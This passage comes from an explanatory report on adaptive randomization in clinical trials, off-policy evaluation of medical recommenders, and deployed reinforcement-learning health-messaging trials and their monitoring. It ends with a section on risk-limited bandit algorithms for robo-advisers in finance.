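$$\frac{\sqrt{p_B(1-p_B)}}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)}+\sqrt{p_B(1-p_B)}}.$$

To maximise statistical power, a trial should give 60% of patients the better treatment if the success rates are 10% and 30%, but the worse one if the rates are 70% and 90%. Some methods avoid favouring the worse treatment by aiming for the split that causes the fewest failures for a given level of power. That split always favours the better treatment, but often only slightly. With success rates of 25% and 35%, it gives the better treatment to 54% of patients.

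### When more patients get the worse treatment

Thall and colleagues simulated trials of up to 200 patients comparing two treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%. On average, Thompson sampling gave the better treatment to 66 more patients than the worse one. But in 14% of trials, it gave the worse treatment to over 20 more patients than the better one.

This can start with very few results. Viele (2026), in *Response Adaptive Randomization*, gives an example in which two treatments are each given to two patients. Both patients recover on one treatment and neither does on the other. Even if both treatments work half the time, this would happen one time in eight. Under a common choice of starting assumptions, Thompson sampling would then calculate a 98% probability that the luckier treatment is better. Nearly all later patients would get that treatment, leaving few chances to correct the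 mistake.

Robertson and colleagues ran their own simulations of 200 patients with the same success rates, but without stopping any trial early. The table shows some of their results. "Damped" Thompson sampling stays close to equal odds at first and adapts more strongly later. The "power-preserving" method aims for the 54% share described above.

| Method | Average extra patients on the better treatment | Chance of over 20 extra on the worse one | Expected recoveries |
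|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 0 | 0% | 60 |
| A coin toss for each patient | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Thompson sampling, damped | 50 | 3.8% | 63 |
| Power-preserving | 17 | 0.3% | 61 |
| Better treatment for everyone | 200 | 0% | 70 |

Robertson and colleagues are right that only some adaptive methods carry a high risk of favouring the worse treatment. But the method that nearly removes this risk produces only one more recovery than equal groups, while Thompson sampling produces five more. In trials of 654 patients, the gains were three and 24. A hospital that chooses a method to avoid the critics' objections therefore gives up most of the benefit to participants that made adaptation attractive.

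The risk also depends on how different the treatments are. Robertson and colleagues found that it fell sharply when the better treatment worked for 45% of patients instead of 35%. Mistakes are most common when the difference is small, but that is also when each one does the least harm. In roughly the worst 2.5% of the 200-patient trials, Thompson sampling gave the worse treatment to 191 patients or more. Giving it to 191 patients instead of the 100 in an equal split would mean about nine fewer recoveries.

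### Why the estimates are biased

Changing the odds can also bias the estimated success rate of each treatment. Suppose a drug works for half of all patients, and a clinic gives it to a second patient only if the first one recovers. Half the time, the first patient does not recover and the clinic's estimate stays at zero. A quarter of the time both patients recover, giving an estimate of 100%, and in the remaining quarter only the first one does, giving 50%. The average estimate is

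$$\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac14(1) + \tfrac14(0.5) = 0.375,$$

although the true rate is 0.5. Bad luck leads to fewer patients, so it goes uncorrected. Good luck leads to more patients, who tend to bring the estimate back down.

Robertson and colleagues give a general formula for trials that do not stop early. If $N$ is the number of patients who get a treatment and $\hat p$ is its estimated success rate, the average error is

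$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N,\hat p)}{\mathbb{E}(N)}.$$

The covariance in the numerator measures how strongly a favourable estimate is associated with a larger group. The error shrinks as the expected group size grows, so it is largest for treatments that few patients receive. The estimated difference between two treatments can be too high or too low, because both estimates can be wrong.

Thall and colleagues found, though, that most of the bias in published simulations came from checking for a winner after every patient and stopping as soon as one appeared. A trial that did this while giving patients equal odds of receiving each treatment was about as biased as the adaptive trials. An equal-odds trial that checked only after every 50 patients and used a different stopping rule had about two-thirds less bias.

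### When the patients change during the trial

A trial may recruit milder cases as it goes on, or hospitals may get better at caring for everyone. If the odds of being assigned to each treatment stay fixed, these changes affect each group about equally. If the odds change too, one group can contain more of the later patients and look better for that reason alone.

Suppose treatments A and B are equally good. In the first half of a trial, each goes to 50 patients, who have a 30% chance of recovery. By luck, 13 recover on A and 17 on B. If Thompson sampling then updated the odds, it would give B to about 80 of the next 100 patients. These later patients have milder disease, and half recover whichever treatment they get.

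| Patients | Recovered on A | Recovered on B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 13 of 50 (26%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 8 points |
| Next 100 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 0 points |
| All 200 | 23 of 70 (33%) | 57 of 130 (44%) | 11 points |

The overall difference is larger than the difference in either half. If the later patients had been as sick as the earlier ones, with 30% recovering on each treatment, the overall difference would have been about 4 points. The rest of the difference appears only because B got most of the healthier patients.

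Comparing patients within each half and averaging the two results removes the effect of the change in patients and gives a difference of 4 points. However, the second half has only 20 patients on A, so its estimate has 56% more variance than with an equal split. Proschan and Evans give a more extreme example, in which odds of 9:1 in the first half of a trial become 1:9 in the second. A fair comparison within each half needs about 2.8 times as many patients as a trial with equal odds.

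Thall and colleagues used simulations to measure how often this kind of drift leads to false conclusions. When the treatments were equally good and there was no drift, 18% of trials using Thompson sampling wrongly found one treatment better. This rate was high partly because the simulations tested for a winner after every patient. It rose to 36% when recovery rates on both treatments increased by 20 percentage points over the trial.

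Robertson and colleagues describe simulated trials with 100 patients in groups of ten. As drift in outcome rates increased from zero to 24 percentage points, the false positive rate rose from 5% to almost 25% with a method designed to benefit participants, but stayed just above 5% with one designed to preserve statistical power. Robertson and colleagues also quote an earlier conclusion that drift is a serious concern only when outcome rates change by more than 25%. That threshold seems too high, given how many false positives the same group of methods can produce with slightly less drift.

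Proschan and Evans think drift is most likely in long platform trials and in trials for infectious diseases, where new strains, vaccines and better care can change death rates within months. REMAP-CAP was a platform trial that studied COVID-19 during the pandemic. Robertson and colleagues note that few researchers have estimated how large this drift is, so designers often have to guess how much protection they need against it.

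### Making adaptation safer

One remedy is to protect the control group's share of patients. Viele describes a trial of 500 patients with four new treatments and a control. Equal groups would have 100 patients each. If adaptation raised the best treatment's group to 300 but cut the control group to 50, the variance of the comparison between them would rise from 0.020 to 0.023, even though the two groups together would have more patients. If the control group stayed at 100 and the best treatment got 250, leaving 150 patients for the other three treatments, the variance would instead fall to 0.014.

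Steering works because the trial can move patients away from the weaker new treatments instead of the control. Patients in the trial are then more likely to get a good treatment, and the trial estimates that treatment's effect more precisely, which helps patients elsewhere. Patients assigned to the control don't get the better odds, even if the control is doing badly. Viele proposes stopping the whole trial as soon as the evidence is clear.

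A trial with two treatments cannot do this, because each extra patient on one means one fewer on the other. Viele works at Berry Consultants, which designs adaptive trials, and says the firm generally avoids changing the odds in two-treatment trials. It made an exception for PROSPECT, which compares two pairs of treatments at once in children with respiratory distress, because the trial's designers wanted to treat the children taking part as well as possible. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, a practical guide, also suggests that fixed odds or fairly restricted adaptation may be better with two treatments.

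Another remedy is to change the odds less often and less sharply. Many trials begin with a "burn-in", a period of equal odds before adaptation starts. In the simulations by Thall and colleagues, a burn-in of 20 patients reduced Thompson sampling's chance of strongly favouring the worse treatment from 14% to 8%. Designers can also set a minimum probability for each treatment, so that all of them keep getting patients. Proschan and Evans accept that such changes help, but would rather keep the odds equal for the entire trial.

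Viele reports that updating the odds after every 20% of the data worked well in simulations of trials with several treatments. Fewer updates also make it easier to deal with drift. An analyst can divide the trial into periods, with a new one starting each time the odds change, and estimate a separate effect for each period, much like the comparison within halves above. This removes the bias if changes over time affect all treatments equally. If a new virus strain makes one drug stop working, the trial no longer has a single treatment effect to estimate, whether or not its odds are fixed.

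The final test can also take account of how the trial assigned patients. A *re-randomization test* keeps every patient's outcome unchanged and reruns the assignment procedure thousands of times, as in the calculation that gave 5.1% for the Michigan babies. If very few reruns produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Robertson and colleagues say this protects against false positives even if the patients change during the trial without anyone knowing. But it can be less likely to detect a real effect, especially if the odds of getting each treatment varied a lot. Standard tests remain valid for some assignment methods if the trial is large enough.

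Proschan and Scott Berry, the president of Viele's firm, debated these issues in *A Discussion with Michael Proschan on Response-Adaptive Randomization* (In the Interim…, August 2025). They agreed that drift and the loss of efficiency with two treatments are potential problems, and that adaptation can make trials with several treatments more efficient, depending on the goal. They disagreed about when researchers should use adaptation.

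Viele, whose firm specialises in adaptive designs, has become less enthusiastic about changing the odds, even in trials with several treatments. In recent simulations, dropping the treatments least likely to be the best gave similar results. This approach is easier to run, and it avoids the bias from drift because the remaining treatments keep constant odds relative to one another. He warns that the simulations leave out some kinds of trial, including platform trials.

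### How often trials use it

*A practical review of response-adaptive randomization* (2026) examined the method's use in clinical practice from 2015 to 2024 and concluded that it "remains limited", despite support from regulators and researchers. Missing data, repeated measurements and different types of outcome make the method harder to use.

Statisticians are much more interested in the subject. In September 2026, Robertson and colleagues introduced a special collection of 19 articles on it. In one of these, *A historical note*, Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) published a reply to Korn and Freidlin's 2011 article that had never appeared in print.

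Some obstacles are administrative. Many British trials pay outside companies to run their randomization, and Robertson and colleagues report that common providers charge for every change in the odds as if it were a change to the trial. Recruitment may also have to pause while the company makes the change. Someone outside the clinical team usually has to handle the interim results so that doctors cannot guess the next assignment.

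Newer bandit algorithms face these obstacles too, and researchers often test them on data from finished trials instead of on new patients. In *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025), Kanrar, Li and colleagues combine one Thompson sampler for a drug's benefits with another for its safety, and let doctors decide how much weight each gets. They tested the method in simulations and on data from a recent dose-finding study, where its conclusions agreed with the study's findings.

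## How do teams that run learning systems on patients limit the risk?

Before a learning recommender chooses anything for a patient, its designers can test it on old records, a method called off-policy evaluation. The test puts nobody at risk, and the designers can drop a system that does badly.

### Reweighting old records

A common method is reweighting. Analysts look for patients who happened to get the treatment the new system would have chosen. If such patients are rare, each one counts for more. The estimated average result under the new system is

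$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

Here $x_i$ describes patient $i$, $a_i$ is the treatment the patient received and $r_i$ is the outcome. The fraction is the patient's weight, which is the new system's chance of choosing that treatment divided by the doctors' chance of choosing it.

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 mild and 1,000 severe cases. Doctors gave a newer drug to half of the mild cases but to only 1% of the severe ones. A proposed system would give it to everyone.

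| Cases | Got the newer drug | Recovered on it | Weight of each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mild | 500 | 350 | 2 |
| 1,000 severe | 10 | 4 | 100 |

Patients who did not get the drug have a weight of zero, so the estimated recovery rate is (350 × 2 + 4 × 100)/2,000, or 55%. The ten severe cases who got the drug account for half of the total weight. One more recovery among them would raise the estimate to 60%, while one more among the mild cases would raise it to only 55.1%.

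Statisticians measure this problem by the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example it is about 39, although 510 patients took the drug. Capping the largest weights would make the estimate steadier, but severe cases would count for less than their real share. If doctors gave the drug to the ten severe patients who looked strongest, reweighting would increase the error, because those ten would be used to represent all 1,000.

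A series of decisions makes the estimate much less reliable, because the weights multiply. Suppose doctors make ten hourly decisions about each patient, with a 50% chance each time of doing what the new system would have done. Only about one patient in 1,000 would get the system's choice all ten times. With 10,000 patient records, the whole estimate would depend on about ten patients.

Warfarin is unusually easy to study from existing records because the ones Bastani and colleagues used included the correct dose for each patient, so they could score every choice without reweighting. They did not test the algorithms on live patients, so they could tell when an algorithm had picked the wrong dose, but not what would have happened to a patient who took it.

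### When to start vasopressin

For most treatments, nobody knows afterwards what the right choice would have been. In septic shock, an infection leads to dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually give norepinephrine to raise it and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but they disagree about when.

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues applied *reinforcement learning* to records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. Reinforcement learning includes bandit algorithms but can also learn a series of decisions whose effects build up over time. The model would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%, according to a summary by Lesnick. It would have started the drug earlier, at a median of four hours after shock began instead of five.

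Patients whose treatment matched the model's advice had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital. If 30% of patients would otherwise die, this would reduce the death rate to about 26%. However, the percentages for vasopressin use imply that at least 56% of patients did not get the drug when the model would have given it, so their records provide no direct evidence of how its advice would have worked.

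Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, praise the study for checking its model on three separate datasets but give several reasons for caution. The analysis did not include whether patients got the right antibiotics promptly or doctors had controlled the source of infection. A missing factor could explain the whole benefit if it were linked to both vasopressin use and death by a ratio of about 1.46. Good early care could plausibly have an effect that large.

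Another concern is the model's reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added one point each time the norepinephrine dose fell. Counting only those two items, a patient whose dose fell 21 times before death could have a positive score. Murray and colleagues recommend checking whether the benefit remains when these small rewards cannot outweigh a death.

They also think the study compared its model with rules that were too easy to beat. One rule waited until the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, although, according to guidelines, some doctors add vasopressin at 0.25 to 0.5. In randomized trials, drugs of this type reduced the risk of death by about 5%, and the uncertainty range included no benefit. Those trials mostly tested whether to use the drugs rather than when, so better timing could still produce a larger benefit, but the records alone are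 weak evidence that it would.

Murray and colleagues note that the study did not report using the model on live patients, but HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that the researchers plan to. They could first learn from a trial that tests the timing of vasopressin without any learning system. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch in random order between a low and a high threshold for starting the drug.

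Under the low threshold, vasopressin is started when the dose of the other blood-pressure drugs reaches 0.1, and under the high one, when it reaches 0.4. The model would have started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, compared with 0.37 in practice, so both doses fall between the trial's thresholds. Doctors can depart from the hospital's current threshold for any patient. If starting early turns out to be worse than starting late, or no better, the case for letting the model treat patients will be much weaker.

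### What happened when systems learned from live users

The best-documented systems that have learned from live users choose messages instead of drugs. In the largest trial, PEARL, Google's Fitbit app encouraged people to walk more. The researchers randomly assigned 13,463 users to four groups (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*). One group got no messages, and the other three got one a day. A learning algorithm chose the messages for one of these groups, a random draw for another, and a fixed rule based on each person's answers to an initial survey for the third. Each method chose from 12 options, which combined six themes, such as planning or social support, with morning or afternoon delivery.

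The table shows how many more steps a day people took with the learning algorithm than in each of the other groups, adjusted for how much they walked before the trial. It covers the 7,711 people with enough data, who had averaged about 5,600 steps a day.

| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 |
| Random messages | +218 | +147 |
| Messages based on the survey | +238 | +135 |

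All the differences in the first month were statistically significant. In the second month, only the difference between learned messages and no messages was significant, and it was not one of the four main comparisons the team had planned for that month. None of those four was significant. The algorithm may have helped people walk a little more, but the trial did not establish that two months of learning worked better than choosing messages at random.

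PEARL also shows that exploration can do little harm when the options are mild. The random group got an arbitrary message every day for 60 days, which is about as much exploration as a system can do, but its members still walked about as much as people who got no messages. The group without messages had the highest withdrawal rate, so there is no sign that random messages drove people away.

The results were similar for StayWell, a texting service for people with symptoms of depression or anxiety. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to get tips chosen by a learning algorithm, tips chosen at random, or no tips. Each day, the algorithm could choose one of six kinds of tip or none, and one of three time windows. Everyone also got a daily question about their mood.

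Among the 1,121 people in the analysis, depression symptoms fell by an average of 25% and anxiety symptoms by 24%, with no significant difference between the groups. Symptoms often improve with time, so the trial cannot show that the texts caused the improvement. An analysis that the researchers had not planned suggested that the system's learning helped people with milder depression, but a new trial would need to confirm this.

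An earlier trial, REINFORCE, had a more encouraging result. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* describes 60 people with diabetes who got either no text messages or messages whose content was varied by a learning algorithm. Electronic pill bottles recorded when they took their medicine. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with the messages, though the true difference could plausibly be from 1.7 to 27.1 points. No group got random messages, so the trial could not separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of any reminder.

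HeartSteps and Oralytics randomized whether to send a prompt each time one was possible, rather than assigning people to groups. In this design, called a *micro-randomized trial*, everyone uses the same app, and researchers can compare what the same person does with and without a prompt.

The HeartSteps app suggests that users take a walk. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports early data from eight people who had used a learning version of the app for 18 to 75 days. In the half hour after each time the app could send a suggestion, they took an average of 125 more steps than in a first week without suggestions. Seven of the eight walked more. There was no comparison group, so some of the increase could have come from the novelty of the app or better weather.

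Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Twice a day, an hour before each person's usual brushing time, it decides whether to send a prompt. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 people who each took part for 70 days. The algorithm, a version of Thompson sampling, appeared to learn when prompts help.

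Apparent learning of this kind can also arise by chance. To check, Trella and colleagues used a method from *Did we personalize?* (2023). They reran the algorithm 500 times in a simulation where prompts made no difference in a given situation, then compared its conclusions with those from the real trial. After this check, prompts still seemed to help people who had been brushing poorly and had received few prompts, on evenings after a day when they had not opened the app. In another situation, the trend looked equally convincing, but chance alone would often produce one like it.

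Each person provided only 140 decisions, so the algorithm combined everyone's data and learned one set of rules. Trella and colleagues note that Piette and colleagues (2022) pooled data the same way in a trial of pain care. In simulations based on the Oralytics data, the average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 when the algorithm learned about each person separately, a difference far too small to matter for dental health.

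### Keeping the odds between limits

The Oralytics designers kept the algorithm's probability of sending a prompt between two limits, one above 0 and the other below 1, so that they could still measure the effect of prompts after the trial.

Yao, Brunskill and colleagues (2020), in *Power Constrained Bandits*, show how to calculate such limits. If the probability of a prompt is $\pi$, the information from each decision is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$. This is greatest at even odds, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero if the system always or never sends a prompt. Write $\Delta$ for the smallest value that gives the trial enough statistical power. The limits are then

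$$\pi_{\min} = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-4\Delta}}{2}, \qquad \pi_{\max} = \frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\Delta}}{2}.$$

If a trial has just enough participants to detect the effect when treatment is assigned at even odds, $\Delta$ is 0.25 and both limits are 50%, so the algorithm cannot personalize treatment. With 56% more participants, $\Delta$ falls to 0.16 and the probability of treatment can range from 20% to 80%. A range of 10% to 90% requires 2.8 times the original number of participants. Yao and colleagues prove that, in a large enough trial, any algorithm that stays within the limits will preserve the required power if the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

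These limits reduce the benefit to participants. If the chance of sending a prompt is capped at 80%, an algorithm that has correctly learned that the prompt helps must still withhold it one time in five. Yao and colleagues measured this loss in simulations of an app like HeartSteps, with 20 users over 90 days. The algorithms reached the target of an 80% chance of detecting the effect only when the limits were in place, and for one algorithm the limits reduced activity by about 100 steps per person per day.

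The calculation depends on what the designers assume beforehand. If they overestimate how much prompts help, the limits will be too loose and the trial may miss the effect. In one simulation, leaving an important factor out of the model cut the chance of detecting the effect to about 40%.

Limits also make the data more useful for testing later systems. The computer sets the odds, so analysts know them exactly and do not have to guess why a doctor made a choice. Analysts weight each decision by one divided by its probability, so a minimum of 20% keeps every weight to at most five, compared with 100 for the severe cases above. PEARL used this kind of reweighting during the trial so that messages it had already sent often would not get an unfair advantage.

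These measures don't guarantee that each participant gets a sensible number of prompts. If the chance of a prompt at each decision stayed at 20%, about 4% of people would get none in a week with 14 decisions. Too many prompts can annoy people into ignoring the app or leaving the trial. The Oralytics team therefore set separate minimum and maximum numbers of prompts, which staff checked every day. The algorithm's reward also included a penalty for prompting someone who had recently had many prompts.

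A minimum probability could cause harm if a treatment is dangerous. A drug trial with a minimum of 20% would have to keep giving one patient in five a treatment that was almost certainly worse. Such a trial would need a *stopping rule*, which ends random assignment once the evidence passes a threshold set in advance. The Harvard ECMO trial ended random assignment this way after four deaths on one treatment. The messaging trials could rely on a fixed end date and participants' freedom to leave. In StayWell, 54 people left by texting "Stop".

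### When the software fails

An ordinary software fault in a learning system can also harm people. In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) sort faults into three levels. A red fault could harm participants or ruin the trial's data, and needs immediate attention. A yellow fault stops the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, which is less urgent if a backup is in place. A green fault only needs to be recorded so that analysts can account for it later.

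Oralytics had a backup for each of the main ways its algorithm could fail. Every morning, the system sent each person's phone a schedule of prompts for the rest of their time in the trial. If the server went down, the phone could follow the last schedule. If the system could not make a proper schedule, it sent each prompt with 50% probability. If new data were missing or corrupted, it saved them but did not learn from them, so a faulty toothbrush reading could not distort everyone's prompts.

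The team needed all three backups. The algorithm's server failed for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones kept working from saved schedules. Because the team had specified the backups in advance, it did not have to change the algorithm mid-trial, which would have made the results harder to interpret.

Some faults got past the automatic protection. Early in the trial, staff noticed on a dashboard that very few people had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another part of the system had timed out before receiving the algorithm's output and had sent blank schedules to some phones. Engineers fixed this on the next business day. A separate engineering fault made the data from seven of the 79 participants unusable.

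*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares Oralytics with MiWaves, a similar app that aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some participants who had joined fraudulently, but nobody passed this information to the algorithm. As a result, the lists of participants no longer matched, and one person got the option meant for another.

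The MiWaves team fixed the mistake within a day. The mistake probably did little harm, because the algorithm only chose whether to send a message. The same mistake in a system that chose drug doses could kill someone. The MiWaves algorithm also crashed twice when it ran out of memory, and the team then added an automatic warning. The warning went off once during the rest of the trial, in time for engineers to add memory.

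StayWell had a larger failure, in which a coding error kept 97 people in the learning group from getting messages as the researchers intended. The researchers left them out of the analysis, losing about one in five of the people who would otherwise have counted in that group. This was a serious loss for the trial, but there is no indication that the error harmed them.

The most serious risk in StayWell was that someone in danger might tell only an automated texting service. The system searched replies for words such as "suicide" and "harm", and staff reviewed each alert within 24 hours. Of 20 alerts, 19 were false alarms, including one set off by the "die" in "San Diego". The other came from a person who wrote about wanting to die. The lead researcher contacted them, confirmed that they were safe and gave details of crisis services. The learning algorithm, which used mood ratings to choose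 tips, played no part in detecting or handling alerts.

Monitoring of this kind is good at finding broken software but may miss an algorithm that works as designed and learns the wrong thing. Trella and colleagues' definition of a learning fault covers technical failures, such as malformed data, but not poor starting assumptions or changes in the population. Monitoring in Oralytics and MiWaves did not detect an unreasonable number of prompts from either algorithm, but this does not show whether the prompts helped.

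### Would the same safeguards work for insulin?

Most of the safety in these trials came from the options available to the algorithms and from the staff. Oralytics used Thompson sampling and PEARL used an epsilon-greedy rule, and neither method guarantees a minimum outcome. The penalty for frequent prompts did make the Oralytics algorithm more cautious, but its worst possible decision was only to send an unhelpful message about brushing or to withhold a helpful one. People can ignore a message, and the next decision comes within a day.

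A system that learned insulin doses would have to fall back on a doctor or an established dosing rule if its server failed. Choosing at random between a dose and no dose would be unsafe, because too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours and too little can also make a patient seriously ill. Last week's schedule would not work either, because the right dose depends on what the patient has eaten and on their current blood sugar.

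The system would also need to rule out some doses before learning began. Trella and colleagues note that when a treatment, such as a drug, can have negative side effects, designers restrict the options according to the patient's current state. For example, a patient whose blood sugar was already low should not be eligible for a larger dose, even if trying it would help the algorithm learn. The safe sets discussed earlier could narrow the choice further, but only if the assumptions behind them about the patient were right.

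A doctor could review every dose before the patient received it. This would prevent many obvious mistakes, though a busy doctor might start approving recommendations without much thought. Review would also make it harder for the system to learn, because the doctor's choices would bias the data, as they do in old patient records. The team would therefore have to record every rejected recommendation and the reason for it.

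Teams can reduce this problem by asking for the doctor's judgement before the random choice instead of after it. The doctor could mark two or three doses as acceptable for a patient, and the algorithm could choose among them with known odds. It would learn more slowly than one that could choose any dose, and it could not test whether a dose outside the doctor's range was better. But no patient would get a dose that their doctor had rejected, and later analysts would know exactly how likely each dose had been.

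## Why are floors and experiments different when the stake is money?

Unlike a clinic testing a drug, an investor can follow a share for years without buying it, because stock exchanges publish prices. This is called *full information*, meaning that the outcomes of unchosen options are visible too. An adviser that watches 20 listed funds for 100 days sees 2,000 daily returns, whichever funds its clients hold. Under bandit feedback, it would see only the return of the fund it chose, so choosing one fund a day would give it 100 returns.

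### What an adviser can learn without buying

Wu and colleagues summarize earlier research showing that, under full information, an algorithm can keep its total shortfall against a baseline below a constant, however long it runs, with essentially no increase in its regret against the best option. With bandit feedback, they note, the regret added by such a floor rises quickly.

Suppose an investor's baseline is a bank deposit and the alternative is a share fund. The investor can start with almost everything in the deposit and gradually move money into the fund only if its published returns exceed the deposit's. The investor then loses very little if the fund does badly, because they held little of it, but misses some early gains if it does well.

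Evidence that investors can gather without investing can still take a long time to accumulate. In *Robo-advising*, Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019) model a market in which shares return 0.875% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, while a safe asset returns 0.2%. At those rates, an investor would need about 140 months of prices, whether or not they bought the shares, before the shares' expected advantage over the safe asset was twice its standard error.

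Published prices also don't show what a large order would cost, because the order can move the price. If buying 10,000 shares quoted at $20 raises the average price to $20.10, the trade costs an extra $1,000. Small test orders are cheap but reveal little about large ones. For someone investing a few thousand dollars, the effect is usually negligible, and Alsabah and colleagues assume that a client's trades do not affect the market. An adviser or lender has much more to learn about people than about prices, such as how much risk a client will accept or whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

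### Learning how much risk a client will accept

A *robo-adviser* is software that recommends or manages investments. It usually starts with a questionnaire about risk, but Alsabah and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same investors completed six standard questionnaires and the results agreed poorly. People also tend to accept more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones. Alsabah and colleagues' robo-adviser therefore learns from the portfolios that clients actually choose.

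Each month, the robo-advisor either picks a portfolio using its current estimate of the client's risk tolerance or asks the client to pick one. Alsabah and colleagues assume that a client who is asked spends an hour on research, worth about $30, or 0.08% of an average account of $37,500. Picking without asking saves that hour, but the estimate of risk tolerance may be out of date or wrong.

In the version they simulate, a portfolio is worth its average return minus $\theta$ times its variance, where $\theta$ measures the client's aversion to risk. The best share of the account to hold in shares is then

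$$w = \frac{\mu - r}{2\theta\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of share returns and $r$ is the safe return. In the market above, a client with a $\theta$ of 5.2 should hold about 41% in shares. But the simulated clients make mistakes. This one acts as if $\theta$ were anywhere from 2.2 to 8.2, so she might choose 96% one month and 26% another.

The robo-adviser converts each choice back into a value of $\theta$ and averages the results. After five choices, the standard error is about 0.8, which corresponds to a range of roughly 35% to 48% in shares. Under one of the paper's theoretical guarantees, it would take about 25,000 choices to identify this client's $\theta$ to the nearest 0.1 with 95% confidence. In the simulations, five choices in each type of market were enough for the robo-adviser's results to come close, within two years, to those of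 an adviser that knew $\theta$ from the start.

Five choices are enough because small errors hardly matter. Holding 48% in shares instead of 41% costs this client the equivalent of about $1.60 a month, while asking her again costs $30.

Asking a client to choose still carries some financial risk, because she holds whatever she chooses for the next month. The robo-adviser also learns her risk tolerance separately for calm, normal and volatile markets, since people's tolerance changes with conditions. It therefore asks a new round of questions in her first volatile market, when she may be least able to answer calmly.

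Alsabah and colleagues assume that the robo-adviser has an accurate model of returns in each type of market and that clients' choices are right on average. If a client were always overconfident, the robo-adviser would learn the wrong $\theta$, however often the client was consulted. They also acknowledge that their algorithm gives little weight to losses during learning, which they consider acceptable for retirement saving but less so for short-term goals.

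In *PreFER*, Wang and Wong (2026) propose a way to learn a client's risk aversion before investing any money. Their robo-adviser describes a proposed investment by its possible gains and losses and the chance of each, and the client scores it. The robo-adviser then revises the proposal until the score is high enough. For a simplified market, they prove that accurate scores identify the client's risk aversion if the client also says whether the proposal is too cautious or too aggressive. Even if the scores are inaccurate, the chance of an acceptable proposal approaches 100% as the client scores more proposals. This is safer than learning from real portfolios, but it again relies on hypothetical answers.

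### Algorithms that penalize risk

Some products have no published prices, so a recommender may have to learn their returns by trying them. Since 2012, researchers have studied bandit algorithms that penalize risk as they do so. A common score for each option is

$$\rho\mu - \sigma^2,$$

where a larger $\rho$ means that the client cares more about the average return and less about variation.

Exploration itself adds variation. If one product always pays $2 and another always pays $6, an investor who alternates between them gets $4 on average with a standard deviation of $2, even though neither product's payout varies. Du and colleagues count this extra risk in their version of the problem and add a floor on the score.

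However, their guarantee requires $\rho$ to exceed $2/(\alpha\mu_0)$, where $\mu_0$ is the baseline's reward and $\alpha$ is the permitted fractional loss. If the baseline's reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\rho$ has to be above 28. An increase of 0.01 in the average reward then outweighs any possible increase in variance, because the variance of a reward between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. The guarantee therefore covers only clients who hardly mind variation, which excludes the cautious clients who most need it.

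Variance can also be a poor measure of danger. Suppose fund A gains 6% in 99 years out of 100 and loses 50% in the other. Fund B gains 11% in half of all years and loses 0.1% in the rest. Both have an average return of about 5.4% and a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points, so their mean-variance scores are nearly the same.

An algorithm can instead penalize *conditional value at risk*, the average result in, say, the worst 1% of years. Fund A loses 50% in those years and fund B loses 0.1%, so the algorithm would prefer fund B. But it first needs information about fund A's bad years, and there is a 61% chance that 50 years of annual returns would include none, even if the investor can see every price.

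### A floor on money actually earned

A floor on expected rewards does little for someone who needs a certain sum to pay a debt, because the rewards actually received can still fall short. Du and colleagues put the floor on rewards actually received, which would suit that person better. Their algorithm tries something new only if the total so far would stay above the floor even if the next choice earned nothing.

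In their model, this floor holds with certainty, not just with high probability. The extra regret from using the baseline stays below a constant, however long the algorithm runs. In simulations with 24 to 144 options, the algorithm also used the baseline less than earlier algorithms did, because it could count good results as soon as they arrived, before confidence bounds had narrowed.

The certainty of staying above the floor depends on rewards never being negative. Suppose an investor puts $1,000 into a one-month product every month. A deposit pays $3, and the floor is 90% of that, or $2.70 a month. After nine months in the deposit, the investor has earned $27, exactly the floor for ten months, and can try a product that might pay nothing. If the new product could lose 20% of the capital, the investor would first need enough surplus to cover the $200 loss and that month's $2.70 floor. The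 deposit earns only 30 cents a month more than the floor, so this would take 676 months, or about 56 years.

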